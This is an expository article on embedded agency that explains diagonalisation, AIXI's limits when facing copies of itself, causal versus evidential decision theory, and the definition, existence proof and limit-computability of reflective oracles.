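# Reflective oracles and optimal predictors: models of agents that reason about themselves

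## Why an agent inside its world cannot simply compute what will happen

Embedded agency is the problem of defining good reasoning and good decisions for an agent that is part of the world it models and acts on. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can model the game without including themselves. The paper calls such agents dualistic. A robot or a trading program can't leave itself out of its model in this way, because its own deliberation is one of the events in its world, and other agents in that world may be trying to predict it.

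An embedded agent must have beliefs about a world that contains those same beliefs. Reflective oracles and optimal predictors are two mathematical tools for making sense of this. Both start from the discovery that the obvious method of working out what the world will do and then choosing the best action can fail, even for an agent with perfect information and unlimited computing power.

### Two programs that know each other's source code

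In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) adds two assumptions. Each player is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) with no limit on time or memory, and each knows the exact state of the world when deliberation begins, including the other's source code.

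Even if two players have everything they need to simulate each other, the simulation may never finish. Suppose the first program runs the second and copies its move, while the second runs the first and plays the opposite. The first program starts by running a copy of the second, which starts by running a copy of the first, and so on, so no copy ever chooses a move. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point to the same regress in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by reasoning about what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

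One can often work out what a program will do without running it, but even this kind of analysis can't get around the loop, because the problem arises however the players predict. Both programs are deterministic, so they will make some definite pair of moves, and one player will lose. But by assumption the loser foresaw the opponent's move and picked the best reply, which wins. If the first player is going to play heads, the second plays tails; then the first, foreseeing tails, plays tails as well; and then the second plays heads. In each of the four possible pairs of moves, the loser would have chosen differently, so the players cannot both predict each other correctly and play the best reply.

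Fallenstein and colleagues quote an early statement of this problem from *Modeling Rational Players*, by the economist Binmore (1987). Binmore imagines that the machines playing a game exchange complete descriptions of themselves beforehand. A universal Turing machine can run any program it receives, so it can then predict its opponent. But Binmore denies that it can "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". In his view, this is the sense in which perfect rationality is unattainable.

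### The program that does the opposite

Each program contains the other's text and so, indirectly, its own. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that this kind of self-reference is possible. For any computable procedure that takes a program text as input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. Programmers call the technique quining. They write a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template, from which the program can rebuild its full source code.

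With self-reference available, the trouble in Matching Pennies shrinks to a single program. Suppose someone offers a universal predictor $P$. Given the text of any program at all, $P$ halts and answers 0 or 1, and whenever the program itself halts with output 0 or 1, the answer is correct. Now write a program $D$ that does three things:

1. It obtains its own source code by quining.
2. It runs $P$ on that source code.
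3. It outputs 0 if $P$ answered 1, and 1 if $P$ answered 0.

$P$ halts on every program, including $D$, so $D$ halts too, with output 0 or 1, and $P$ is wrong about it. The argument assumes nothing about how $P$ works, so no such predictor exists. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation because the original version builds an object that differs from the first item of a list in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on down the diagonal. The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", has the same structure.

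The second player in Matching Pennies wants to behave exactly as $D$ does. Any opponent who can run your predictor and gains when you are wrong has the same incentive. So $D$ is less contrived than it looks, which matters because a predictor that failed only on contrived programs would be good enough for most purposes. Demski and Garrabrant give an example without games, in which someone must draw an accurate map of a road still under construction while the construction crew reads the map and builds the road to make the map wrong.

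### Why a stronger machine does not help

A player with more than ordinary computing power can avoid these difficulties if the second player is an ordinary program. Computability theorists study stronger machines by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle answers whether any given ordinary program ever halts. If only the first player has one, it can check whether the second player's program halts and, if the answer is yes, run that program to find its move without the risk of running forever.

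If both players have the same oracle, the original problem returns, because the second player is now an oracle machine and the halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. A second, stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the first. Predicting machines that use the second oracle would require a third, and so on. At every level, one can write a version of $D$ that consults the supposed predictor for its own level and does the opposite of what it predicts. This gives an infinite hierarchy in which each type of machine can predict the types below it but not its own.

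An agent outside its world could be given more computational power than everything it has to predict. This doesn't work for two agents of the same kind that share a world, because they can't each be more powerful than the other.

### Mixed strategies

Game theory already had an answer to Matching Pennies. A player may choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, rather than a pure strategy, which assigns probability 1 to a single action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own.

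Suppose the first player shows heads with probability $p$. The second player then wins with probability $p$ by playing tails and with probability $1-p$ by playing heads. If $p$ is above one half, the second player should always play tails, but then the first player should switch to tails, the second to heads, and so on. The second player is indifferent only at $p = 1/2$. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the unique equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds. Knowing that an opponent will toss a fair coin does not help a player win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that the meaning of such a mixed strategy is disputed. It may be a real act of randomising, or only the opponents' uncertainty about what a player will do.

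The corresponding notion in computing is a probabilistic Turing machine, a Turing machine with an unlimited supply of random coin flips. It has no single output on a given input, only a probability for each possible output. Those probabilities may add up to less than 1, since the machine may also run forever. (Mathematicians call such a deficient distribution a semimeasure.)

A probabilistic machine can play heads half the time, but Demski and Garrabrant think this doesn't settle the matter, because the programmer would have put the equilibrium in by hand. Two machines that tried to reach it by reasoning about each other would start running each other's code and get stuck in the infinite loop again. Fallenstein and colleagues object that a game-theoretic description must begin with a list of the players, whereas in the physical world players are objects, just as rocks and clouds are, and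 nothing marks them as players. Wyeth and colleagues object that equilibrium is not a Bayesian notion of optimality and doesn't explain why players who start out uncertain should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

### Learning about a world that contains equals

That last objection matters because real agents don't begin with each other's source code. They have to learn, and the standard idealisation of learning is the Bayesian mixture. The agent lists the hypotheses $\nu$ it takes seriously and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu)$. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it predicts the next percept $e$ by a weighted average:

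$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a)$$

It then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescales the weights so they sum to 1 again.

Suppose a player of repeated Matching Pennies considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the opponent always shows heads or that the opponent tosses a fair coin. After three heads in a row, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the player expects a fourth head with probability 17/18. Now suppose the opponent actually alternates between heads and tails, which neither hypothesis describes. The first tail eliminates "always heads", and from then on the player gives heads a probability of one half in every round, even though the pattern is simple.

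A prior has a grain of truth when it gives positive probability to what is actually true. With such a prior, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if the world is not stationary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates this classical theorem, which goes back to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962.

This is a reason to put as much on the list as possible, and the Solomonoff prior puts every program on it. If a universal Turing machine is given random bits as its program, a particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. That probability is the program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Prediction with this prior, called Solomonoff induction, converges to correct beliefs for data from any computable source (Leike and Hutter,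 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*). No program can compute the prior exactly, because some programs never halt and no general test identifies them. But a program can approximate it from below by running more and more candidates for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have produced the data so far. Computability theorists call such a quantity lower semicomputable.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions. In Demski and Garrabrant's notation it chooses

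$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from the right. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that produce the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when the universal machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket is the total reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and choose the best action at each later step. AIXI therefore plans perfectly under a prior that covers every computable environment.

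AIXI itself is not in any of those environments. The hypotheses are lower semicomputable, and so, as Meulemans and colleagues note, is the mixture of them all, which means that the *predictor* still belongs to its own list. It is the step from prediction to action that leaves the list. To choose, AIXI must establish which of two expected rewards is larger, when each is available only as the limit of estimates that come without error bars. If the two are exactly equal, the estimates can trade places forever, and a program that reports the current leader never settles. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not even limit-computable, meaning that no program's successive guesses at its actions are sure to converge to the right ones, even without any signal that they are close. (They recover limit-computability for an agent that may fall short of the optimum by some small $\varepsilon$.)

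The first AIXI therefore gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) conclude in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI cannot accurately model a game against a copy of itself. The convergence theorem no longer applies, but this doesn't prove that AIXI plays badly, as Demski and Garrabrant are careful to say. Over any stretch of data, AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but it loses the guarantees about its actions, which all assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

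Adding AIXI to the list does not solve the problem, because the best agent for the longer list is a new agent that will typically be missing from that list too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise place AIXI at a harder level of incomputability than the environments it considers, which puts it a rung above them on the ladder of oracles.

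### What "choosing" means from the inside

A second difficulty concerns decisions. An agent outside its world can treat the world as a function from actions to results and pick the action with the best result. When the agent is inside the world, its action is itself a fact about the world, and other facts may be correlated with it.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and colleagues picture a robot that simulates its surroundings once for each of two actions, replacing the output signal of its decision-making component with that action and leaving everything else unchanged. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action $a$ that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$ of utility $u$.

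Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend different actions in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent defects because its choice does not cause its twin's choice, and defecting yields one unit more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both get 1. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that its twin cooperates too, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and both copies cooperate.

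Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning for embedded agents, arguing that similarity between agents is a real feature of the world that a good predictor should use. A causal theorist will reply that an action's being good news is not a reason to take it. Evidential decision theory also has a technical problem. If an agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take some action, that action has probability zero, and the conditional expectation is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. Classical game theory takes the causal approach, since checking for a Nash equilibrium means changing each player's strategy while holding the others fixed.

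### Two ways out

The contradiction in Matching Pennies arises only if a predictor must make exact, definite predictions about machines as powerful as itself. Giving up either exactness or definiteness avoids it.

The first solution keeps predictions exact. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that use that same oracle, and it answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. This single oracle replaces the hierarchy of oracles, so agents can reason about others as powerful as themselves. However, the agents still have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of what they believe, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

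The second way out drops that assumption. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one hasn't had the resources to compute. Similarly, an agent can know an opponent's source code without knowing its move, so it looks for the best estimate it can compute with the resources it has. An optimal predictor is an efficient program such that no other efficient program has an expected squared error lower by more than a vanishing amount. It may be wrong about any particular case, and where the world reacts to the estimate, one still has to find an estimate that remains accurate after the reaction.

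## What a reflective oracle is and why one exists

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle takes a machine $M$, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability $p$, and answers whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. It must answer correctly unless the two probabilities are equal, in which case it may answer at random.

### The two conditions

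The programs are probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines with two extra instructions. One flips a coin with any rational probability of heads, and the other calls the oracle. A query is a pair $(M, p)$ of a machine and a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle's reply, $O(M, p)$, is 0 or 1 and may be random.

For now, suppose that $M$ halts with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1. Write $M^O$ for the output of $M$ when it runs with oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every such query:

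$$\mathbb{P}(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p) = 1) = 1$$

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p) = 0) = 1$$

If the probability equals $p$, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

Different calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2 on some borderline query. A program that asks this query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1 will output 1 with probability 1/4. Because calls are independent, a table listing the probability of answering 1 for each query describes an oracle completely.

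The definition can be used to check such a table, but it does not show how to construct one. The entries determine how every machine behaves, and that behaviour determines which entries are acceptable. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this dependence, a table whose answers are correct for machines that use those same answers.

### Liars and truth-tellers

The program $D$ of the previous section defeated every predictor by doing the opposite of what it predicted. Its counterpart here is a machine $L$ that asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite answer:

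$$L^O = 1 - O(L, 1/2)$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $1-x$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. But then $x = 1$ and $L$ never outputs 1, a contradiction. If $1-x$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and $L$ would always output 1, again a contradiction. Therefore $x = 1/2$, so every reflective oracle must answer this query by tossing a fair coin.

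The oracle is still informative about $L$. It always answers 1 when asked whether $L$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, and always answers 0 when the threshold is 0.7. Any machine can therefore estimate the output probability of $L$ to any desired accuracy, but it can't predict what $L$ will output on a particular run.

If the liar uses a different threshold, the oracle has to randomize with a biased coin. Suppose the machine $L'$ returns $1 - O(L', 0.3)$. The same argument rules out every case except $1 - x = 0.3$, so the oracle answers 1 with probability $x = 0.7$, and $L'$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

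A reflective oracle can answer consistently even when a machine repeats a query to detect randomising. Suppose a machine asks about itself at threshold 1/2 a thousand times, and outputs 0 if every answer is 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. If $x$ is again the probability of answering 1, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1 - x^{1000}$, which must equal one half by the argument used for $L$. So $x$ is about 0.9993. With two calls instead of a thousand, $x$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The oracle's answer probabilities may therefore have to be irrational, even though every threshold in a query is rational.

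According to Wyeth and colleagues, the diagonal argument no longer refutes the oracle because these machines cannot establish that a probability is *exactly* equal to a threshold. They can query thresholds slightly above and below the probability, but this only narrows the range in which it can lie.

The machine $T^O = O(T, 1/2)$ outputs whatever the oracle answers about it, so if the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $x$ too. The oracle must always answer 1 if $x$ is above $1/2$ and always answer 0 if $x$ is below $1/2$. At exactly $1/2$ there is a tie, and the oracle may randomize. The consistent values of $x$ are therefore 0, $1/2$ and 1, and the definition does not favour any of them.

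Each of the three belongs to some complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any prescribed answers to any set of queries, some oracle gives those answers and is reflective on all the other queries. If the prescribed answer for $T$ is 1, the machine outputs 1, which makes that answer correct. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about what some programs do. When agents who use the oracle play a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle also determines which equilibrium they play.

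### Machines that may never halt

The discussion so far covers only machines that halt with probability 1. A Solomonoff-type prior needs an oracle that works for every program, and no general test can identify the programs that halt. For some programs, whether they halt depends on the oracle, as with a machine that queries the oracle about itself and runs forever if the answer is 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues therefore replace the second condition with a stronger one:

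$$\mathbb{P}(M^O = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p) = 0) = 1$$

For a machine that always halts with output 0 or 1, this is the same condition as before, since the two output probabilities add up to 1. For other machines, it leaves a range of thresholds where it doesn't determine the oracle's answer. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.5 and 0 at every threshold above 0.8. Neither requirement applies between 0.5 and 0.8.

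Leike and colleagues allow the oracle to give any answer anywhere in this gap. It could answer 0 at threshold 0.6 and 1 at threshold 0.7, though no single probability fits both answers. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every machine has a cutoff $q$ somewhere in its gap. The oracle answers 1 at thresholds below $q$ and 0 at thresholds above it, and it may randomise only at $q$ itself. They call this a *step* reflective oracle because its answers drop from 1 to 0 in a single step. They attribute the idea to the 2015 paper, whose existence proof produces a cutoff for every machine.

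The cutoff can serve as a probability. If the oracle's cutoff for the machine above is 0.7, then to anyone who relies on the oracle, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The oracle assigns 0.2 of the missing 0.3 to output 1 and 0.1 to output 0. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, defines the *completion* of a machine in this way, with the cutoff $q$ as the probability of 1 and $1-q$ as the probability of 0. Completion turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution. If the machine always halts with output 0 or 1, no probability is missing and completion changes nothing.

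A program can find the cutoff by bisection. If the cutoff is 0.7, the program first queries the oracle at 0.5 and gets 1, so the cutoff is at least 0.5. It then gets 0 at 0.75 and 1 at 0.625, and each answer halves the remaining interval. If a threshold equals the cutoff, the oracle may answer at random, but the search still converges to the right number. For example, if the cutoff is 0.5 and the first answer is 1, the search moves to the upper half, where every later answer is 0, so it converges down to 0.5. Under the looser definition of Leike and colleagues, the search can end at different points on different runs, and they define the completed probability as the average of those end points.

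Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) turns this search into a program that halts with probability 1. In each round, the program queries the oracle about the midpoint of the current interval and flips a fair coin. On heads, it stops and outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it continues with the half of the interval that the answer selected. For a cutoff of 0.7, the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.7. The program stops in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.7. It can therefore replace a machine that might run forever, and it is at least as likely as that machine to produce each output.

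For a program that never halts and never calls the oracle, the cutoff can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the oracle has not discovered what the program "would have" output. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for any probability distribution over infinite sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle completes a never-halting program to that distribution. No single oracle can do this for every distribution, because there are more distributions than programs. In particular, the cutoffs of a program that only loops can encode the answers to the halting problem.

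### More than two possible outputs

An agent with three actions, or an environment with many possible observations, needs a larger output alphabet. Wyeth and colleagues let the query name an input $x$ and an output symbol $\alpha$ as well. The oracle $O_\alpha(M, x, p)$ then reports whether $M$, given $x$, outputs $\alpha$ with probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda(\alpha \mid x)$ be the probability that the machine halts with output $\alpha$. For each machine and input there must be cutoffs $q_\alpha$, one per symbol, such that

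$$\sum_\alpha q_\alpha = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q_\alpha \geq \lambda(\alpha \mid x) \text{ for every } \alpha$$

As before, the oracle answers 1 for thresholds below $q_\alpha$ and 0 for thresholds above it.

With two symbols, a single cutoff $q$ is enough because the other is $1-q$. The requirement that the cutoffs sum to 1 matters when there are three. For example, a machine might output each of three symbols with probability 0.2 and run forever with probability 0.4. If the oracle could assign the missing 0.4 separately for each symbol, it could give all three a cutoff of 0.6. Each cutoff would look acceptable alone, but they would sum to 1.8 and so would not form a probability distribution.

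Agents produce actions, while environments produce percepts. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for both, because an agent has to predict its environment and the environment may contain agents, so separate oracles would have to answer questions about each other. Each symbol has a type, the cutoffs sum to 1 within each type, and an output of the wrong type counts as a failure to halt.

### The proof that a reflective oracle exists

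Each machine considered so far had at least one consistent answer. It does not follow that a single oracle can give consistent answers about every machine. There are infinitely many machines, and each may ask about any of the others. Fallenstein and colleagues solve for all of them at once. (For some finite sets of queries they also give a more elementary proof, which derives the oracle from a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game.)

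The main proof starts from a guess made up of two functions. The first, $\text{query}(M,p)$, is the guessed probability that the oracle answers 1 to $(M,p)$, and the second, $\text{eval}(M)$, is the guessed probability that $M$ outputs 1. The guess can be badly wrong, and the two functions need not be consistent with each other.

Next, the proof defines which revised guesses, $\text{query}'$ and $\text{eval}'$, are acceptable responses to a given guess. The rule for the oracle's answers follows the definition of reflectivity:

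$$\text{query}'(M,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{eval}(M) > p \\ 0 & \text{if } \text{eval}(M) < p \\ \text{any number in } [0,1] & \text{if } \text{eval}(M) = p \end{cases}$$

The rule for machines involves only the next step of computation. Here "machine" includes the contents of the tapes, so the state that $M$ reaches after one step counts as another machine, $N$.

- If $M$ makes an ordinary step to $N$, then $\text{eval}'(M) = \text{eval}(N)$.
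- If $M$ flips a coin, $\text{eval}'(M)$ is the average of the values of the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If $M$ calls the oracle, the rule is the same, except that the weights come from the guessed probability of each answer.
- If $M$ halts with output 0 or 1, then $\text{eval}'(M)$ is 0 or 1. If it halts with anything else, the value is arbitrary.

Let $f$ be the map that takes each guess to the set of acceptable responses. A fixed point of $f$ is a guess that belongs to its own set of responses. At such a point, $\text{eval}(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 within any given number of steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within that number of steps. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of steps. As the number grows, the bounds approach

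$$\mathbb{P}(M^O = 1) \;\leq\; \text{eval}(M) \;\leq\; 1 - \mathbb{P}(M^O = 0)$$

For a machine that always halts with output 0 or 1, the two ends coincide, and $\text{eval}(M)$ is the true probability. For any other machine, $\text{eval}(M)$ is the cutoff. A program that loops forever can have different values, because the one-step rule requires only that each state have the same value as the next, and no final output fixes that value.

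It remains to show that $f$ has a fixed point, and the liar $L$ shows the idea on a small scale. Let $x$ be the guessed probability that the oracle answers 1 to $(L, 1/2)$, and collapse the steps of $L$ into one. The set of acceptable responses is then

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } x < 1/2 \\ [0,1] & \text{if } x = 1/2 \\ \{0\} & \text{if } x > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

On a graph, this is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at $x = 1/2$, and a horizontal line at height 0. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, and the vertical drop crosses the diagonal at $x = 1/2$.

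Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that Nash equilibria exist, generalises this picture. Because there are infinitely many machines, Fallenstein and colleagues need Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem to infinite dimensions. Fan's theorem applies to a map that takes each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty closed convex subset of that set. If the map also has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own image.

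The guesses form a suitable set. Each guess is a countable list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of two such lists is also such a list, so the set is convex. It is compact by Tychonoff's theorem because it is a product of closed, bounded intervals.

The rules treat each entry of a response separately. Given a guess, they either fix the entry at one number or let it take any value in $[0,1]$. The set of acceptable responses to the guess is therefore nonempty, closed and convex, where convex means that any weighted average of two acceptable responses is also acceptable.

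The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of guesses and a sequence of acceptable responses to them both converge, the limiting response is acceptable for the limiting guess. This holds for $\text{eval}'$ because the rules only take averages, which vary continuously. For $\text{query}'$, if the limiting value of $\text{eval}(M)$ is greater than $p$, then the values of $\text{eval}(M)$ are greater than $p$ from some point in the sequence onwards, so the responses from that point are all 1 and their limit is 1. The case below $p$ is symmetrical, and when the limiting value equals $p$, any limiting response is acceptable.

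This last step depends on the freedom at ties. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 definitely, the liar's responses at $x = 1/2$ would be only 0 and 1, which is not a convex set, and the graph would miss the diagonal. Requiring the answer 1 at every tie would restore convexity, but the graph would no longer be closed, because guesses slightly above $1/2$ all have the response 0. A closed graph must include both 0 and 1 at $x = 1/2$, and convexity then requires everything between them, so the oracle must be free to use any probability at a tie. With only definite answers, the set of guesses would not be convex either, because the midpoint between an oracle that answers 0 and one that answers 1 is an oracle that answers 1 with probability $1/2$. No other proof could show that deterministic answers work, because $L$ is a direct counterexample.

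In a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), Wyeth pointed out a small omission in this kind of argument. Testing the graph with sequences is enough only if the space has a suitable notion of distance. This space has one because there are only countably many queries and machines, and Wyeth and colleagues include the check in their own proof. For larger alphabets, they replace the number $\text{eval}(M)$ with a probability distribution over outputs. The one-step rules only average such distributions, so the result is always a distribution and the cutoffs sum to 1.

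The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues therefore call the 2015 proof non-constructive, and they proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable.

### A complete list that diagonalisation cannot escape

Eisenstat explains precisely what happens to the diagonal argument when machines have access to a reflective oracle. A function $g$ from the natural numbers to $[0,1]$ is *$O$-computable* if some machine with oracle $O$ halts with probability 1 on every input $n$, outputs 1 with probability $g(n)$, and otherwise outputs 0. For any reflective oracle $O$, there is a list of functions $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that contains every $O$-computable function, and a single machine with oracle $O$ can compute the whole list. Each $f_i$ is the completion of the $i$-th machine.

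Ordinary computable functions that are defined on every input have no such list. If they did, the function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would be computable, yet it would differ from every entry. The closest analogue for probabilities is $g(n) = 1 - f_n(n)$. It is $O$-computable, so it appears on the list as some $f_i$. At $n = i$ this gives the liar-like equation $f_i(i) = 1 - f_i(i)$, whose solution is $f_i(i) = 1/2$, so there is no contradiction.

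Eisenstat's title refers to a theorem of William Lawvere. If the points of a space $X$ can index all the maps from $X$ to $Y$, then every map from $Y$ to itself has a fixed point. The converse problem is to find such an $X$ when $Y$ is the interval $[0,1]$ and all the maps are continuous. Eisenstat solves a version in which computability with a reflective oracle replaces continuity, and leaves the topological question open. He also derives Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from his result, but acknowledges that this is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem.

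## What it takes to compute a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable by giving an explicit algorithm that searches for one. For each query, the algorithm produces an infinite sequence of estimates that converges to the probability that the oracle answers 1.

Limit computation is much weaker than computing a number like π, where a program can output a thousand digits and stop. Wyeth and colleagues call a quantity *estimable* if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance. Limit computation gives no such control over the error. For the halting problem, for example, a program can guess "never halts" and switch to "halts" if the program under study stops. Its guesses always converge to the truth, but no guess of "never halts" is certain.

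### Searching a tree of partial oracles

The search starts from a list of all possible queries, $q_1, q_2, q_3, \ldots$ A *$k$-partial oracle* gives each of the first $k$ queries a value between 0 and 1 that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. This value approximates the probability of answering 1. For $k = 3$, each of the three queries has nine possible values, so there are 729 partial oracles.

Leike and colleagues need a test that rejects bad partial oracles in finite time, even though machines may run forever or ask queries further down the list. So they run each machine under restrictions:

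- The run ends after $k$ steps, or as soon as the machine asks a query that is not among the first $k$.
- If the machine asks a query with value $a$, it receives the answer 1 with probability $a - 2^{-k-1}$ and the answer 0 with probability $1 - a - 2^{-k-1}$. Otherwise the run ends. (A negative probability counts as zero.)

The subtracted $2^{-k-1}$ is half a grid step, which allows for rounding. If the oracle's true value is within half a grid step of $a$, the machine gets each answer no more often than it would from the oracle. A restricted run's chance of producing an output is therefore a lower bound on the true chance.

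A partial oracle passes the test if it respects these lower bounds. For each of the first $k$ queries $(M, p)$, the value must be 1 if the lower bound on output 1 is above $p$, and 0 if the lower bound on output 0 is above $1-p$. Checking this takes finite work, since it involves running $k$ machines for at most $k$ steps each.

The partial oracles form a tree, with the $k$-partial oracles at level $k$. A partial oracle at level $k+1$ *extends* one at level $k$ if no value on the first $k$ queries changes by more than $2^{-k-1}$. Each old value can therefore stay the same or move one step on the finer grid, while the new query can take any value. The search picks an extension that passes the test and continues. If no extension passes, it backtracks and tries another branch.

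The liar $L$, which returns the opposite of the oracle's answer about it, illustrates the search. Suppose $(L, 1/2)$ is the first query and, for simplicity, that $L$ finishes in three steps. At level 1 its value can be 0, 1/2 or 1. (Leike and colleagues count only two starting points, but their definition allows all three.) If the search starts from 0, it can move up to 1/4 at level 2 and 3/8 at level 3. With the value 3/8, $L$ receives the answer 0, and so outputs 1, with probability at least $5/8 - 1/16 = 9/16$. This is above 1/2, so the test requires the value 1, and 3/8 fails. Lower values make this probability higher, so they fail too, and the search has to go back to level 1. Starting from 1 fails in the same way. Starting from 1/2, the search can stay at 1/2, where the lower bounds on the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 are both 7/16, so the test doesn't restrict the value.

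### Why the search settles

The search never runs out of branches, because the tree contains an infinite path on which every partial oracle passes the test. Rounding the values of any reflective oracle to the nearest grid point at each level gives such a path. The test requires a rounded value to be 1 only when the machine's true probability of outputting 1 is above $p$. In that case the oracle always answers 1, and rounding leaves that value unchanged. Leike and colleagues describe their proof as constructive, and the search procedure is explicit, but the guarantee that it succeeds relies on the earlier theorem that a reflective oracle exists, which is proved by a fixed-point argument.

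The search also can't stay forever on a branch that contains no infinite path. Each partial oracle has finitely many extensions at the next level, so if no infinite path runs through it, only finitely many partial oracles lie below it. The search exhausts them and never returns. It therefore changes its choice at level 1 only finitely often. Once that choice is final, it changes its choice at level 2 only finitely often, and so on. After the choice at level $k$ is final, the values on the first $k$ queries can change by at most $2^{-k-1} + 2^{-k-2} + \cdots = 2^{-k}$, so they converge.

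The limit is reflective because the lower bounds rise towards the true output probabilities as $k$ grows. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$, the lower bound eventually exceeds $p$, and from then on the test forces the value to be 1. Leike and colleagues prove this for machines with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to larger alphabets.

### Weaker than a halting oracle

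A reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem, even though it reports on the output of every machine. Let $M$ run some program and output 1 if the program finishes, and consider the query $(M, 1/2)$. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1. If it never halts, $M$ has no output, and the oracle may answer either 0 or 1. So an answer of 0 proves that the program runs forever, but the program may or may not halt if the answer is 1.

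Leike and colleagues show that using the oracle more cleverly does not avoid this. Let $O$ be a limit-computable reflective oracle, and suppose that some machine with access to $O$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 when a given program halts, and below 1/2 when it doesn't. Querying $O$ about this machine at threshold 1/2 gives a definite, correct answer, so the query is a deterministic halting test.

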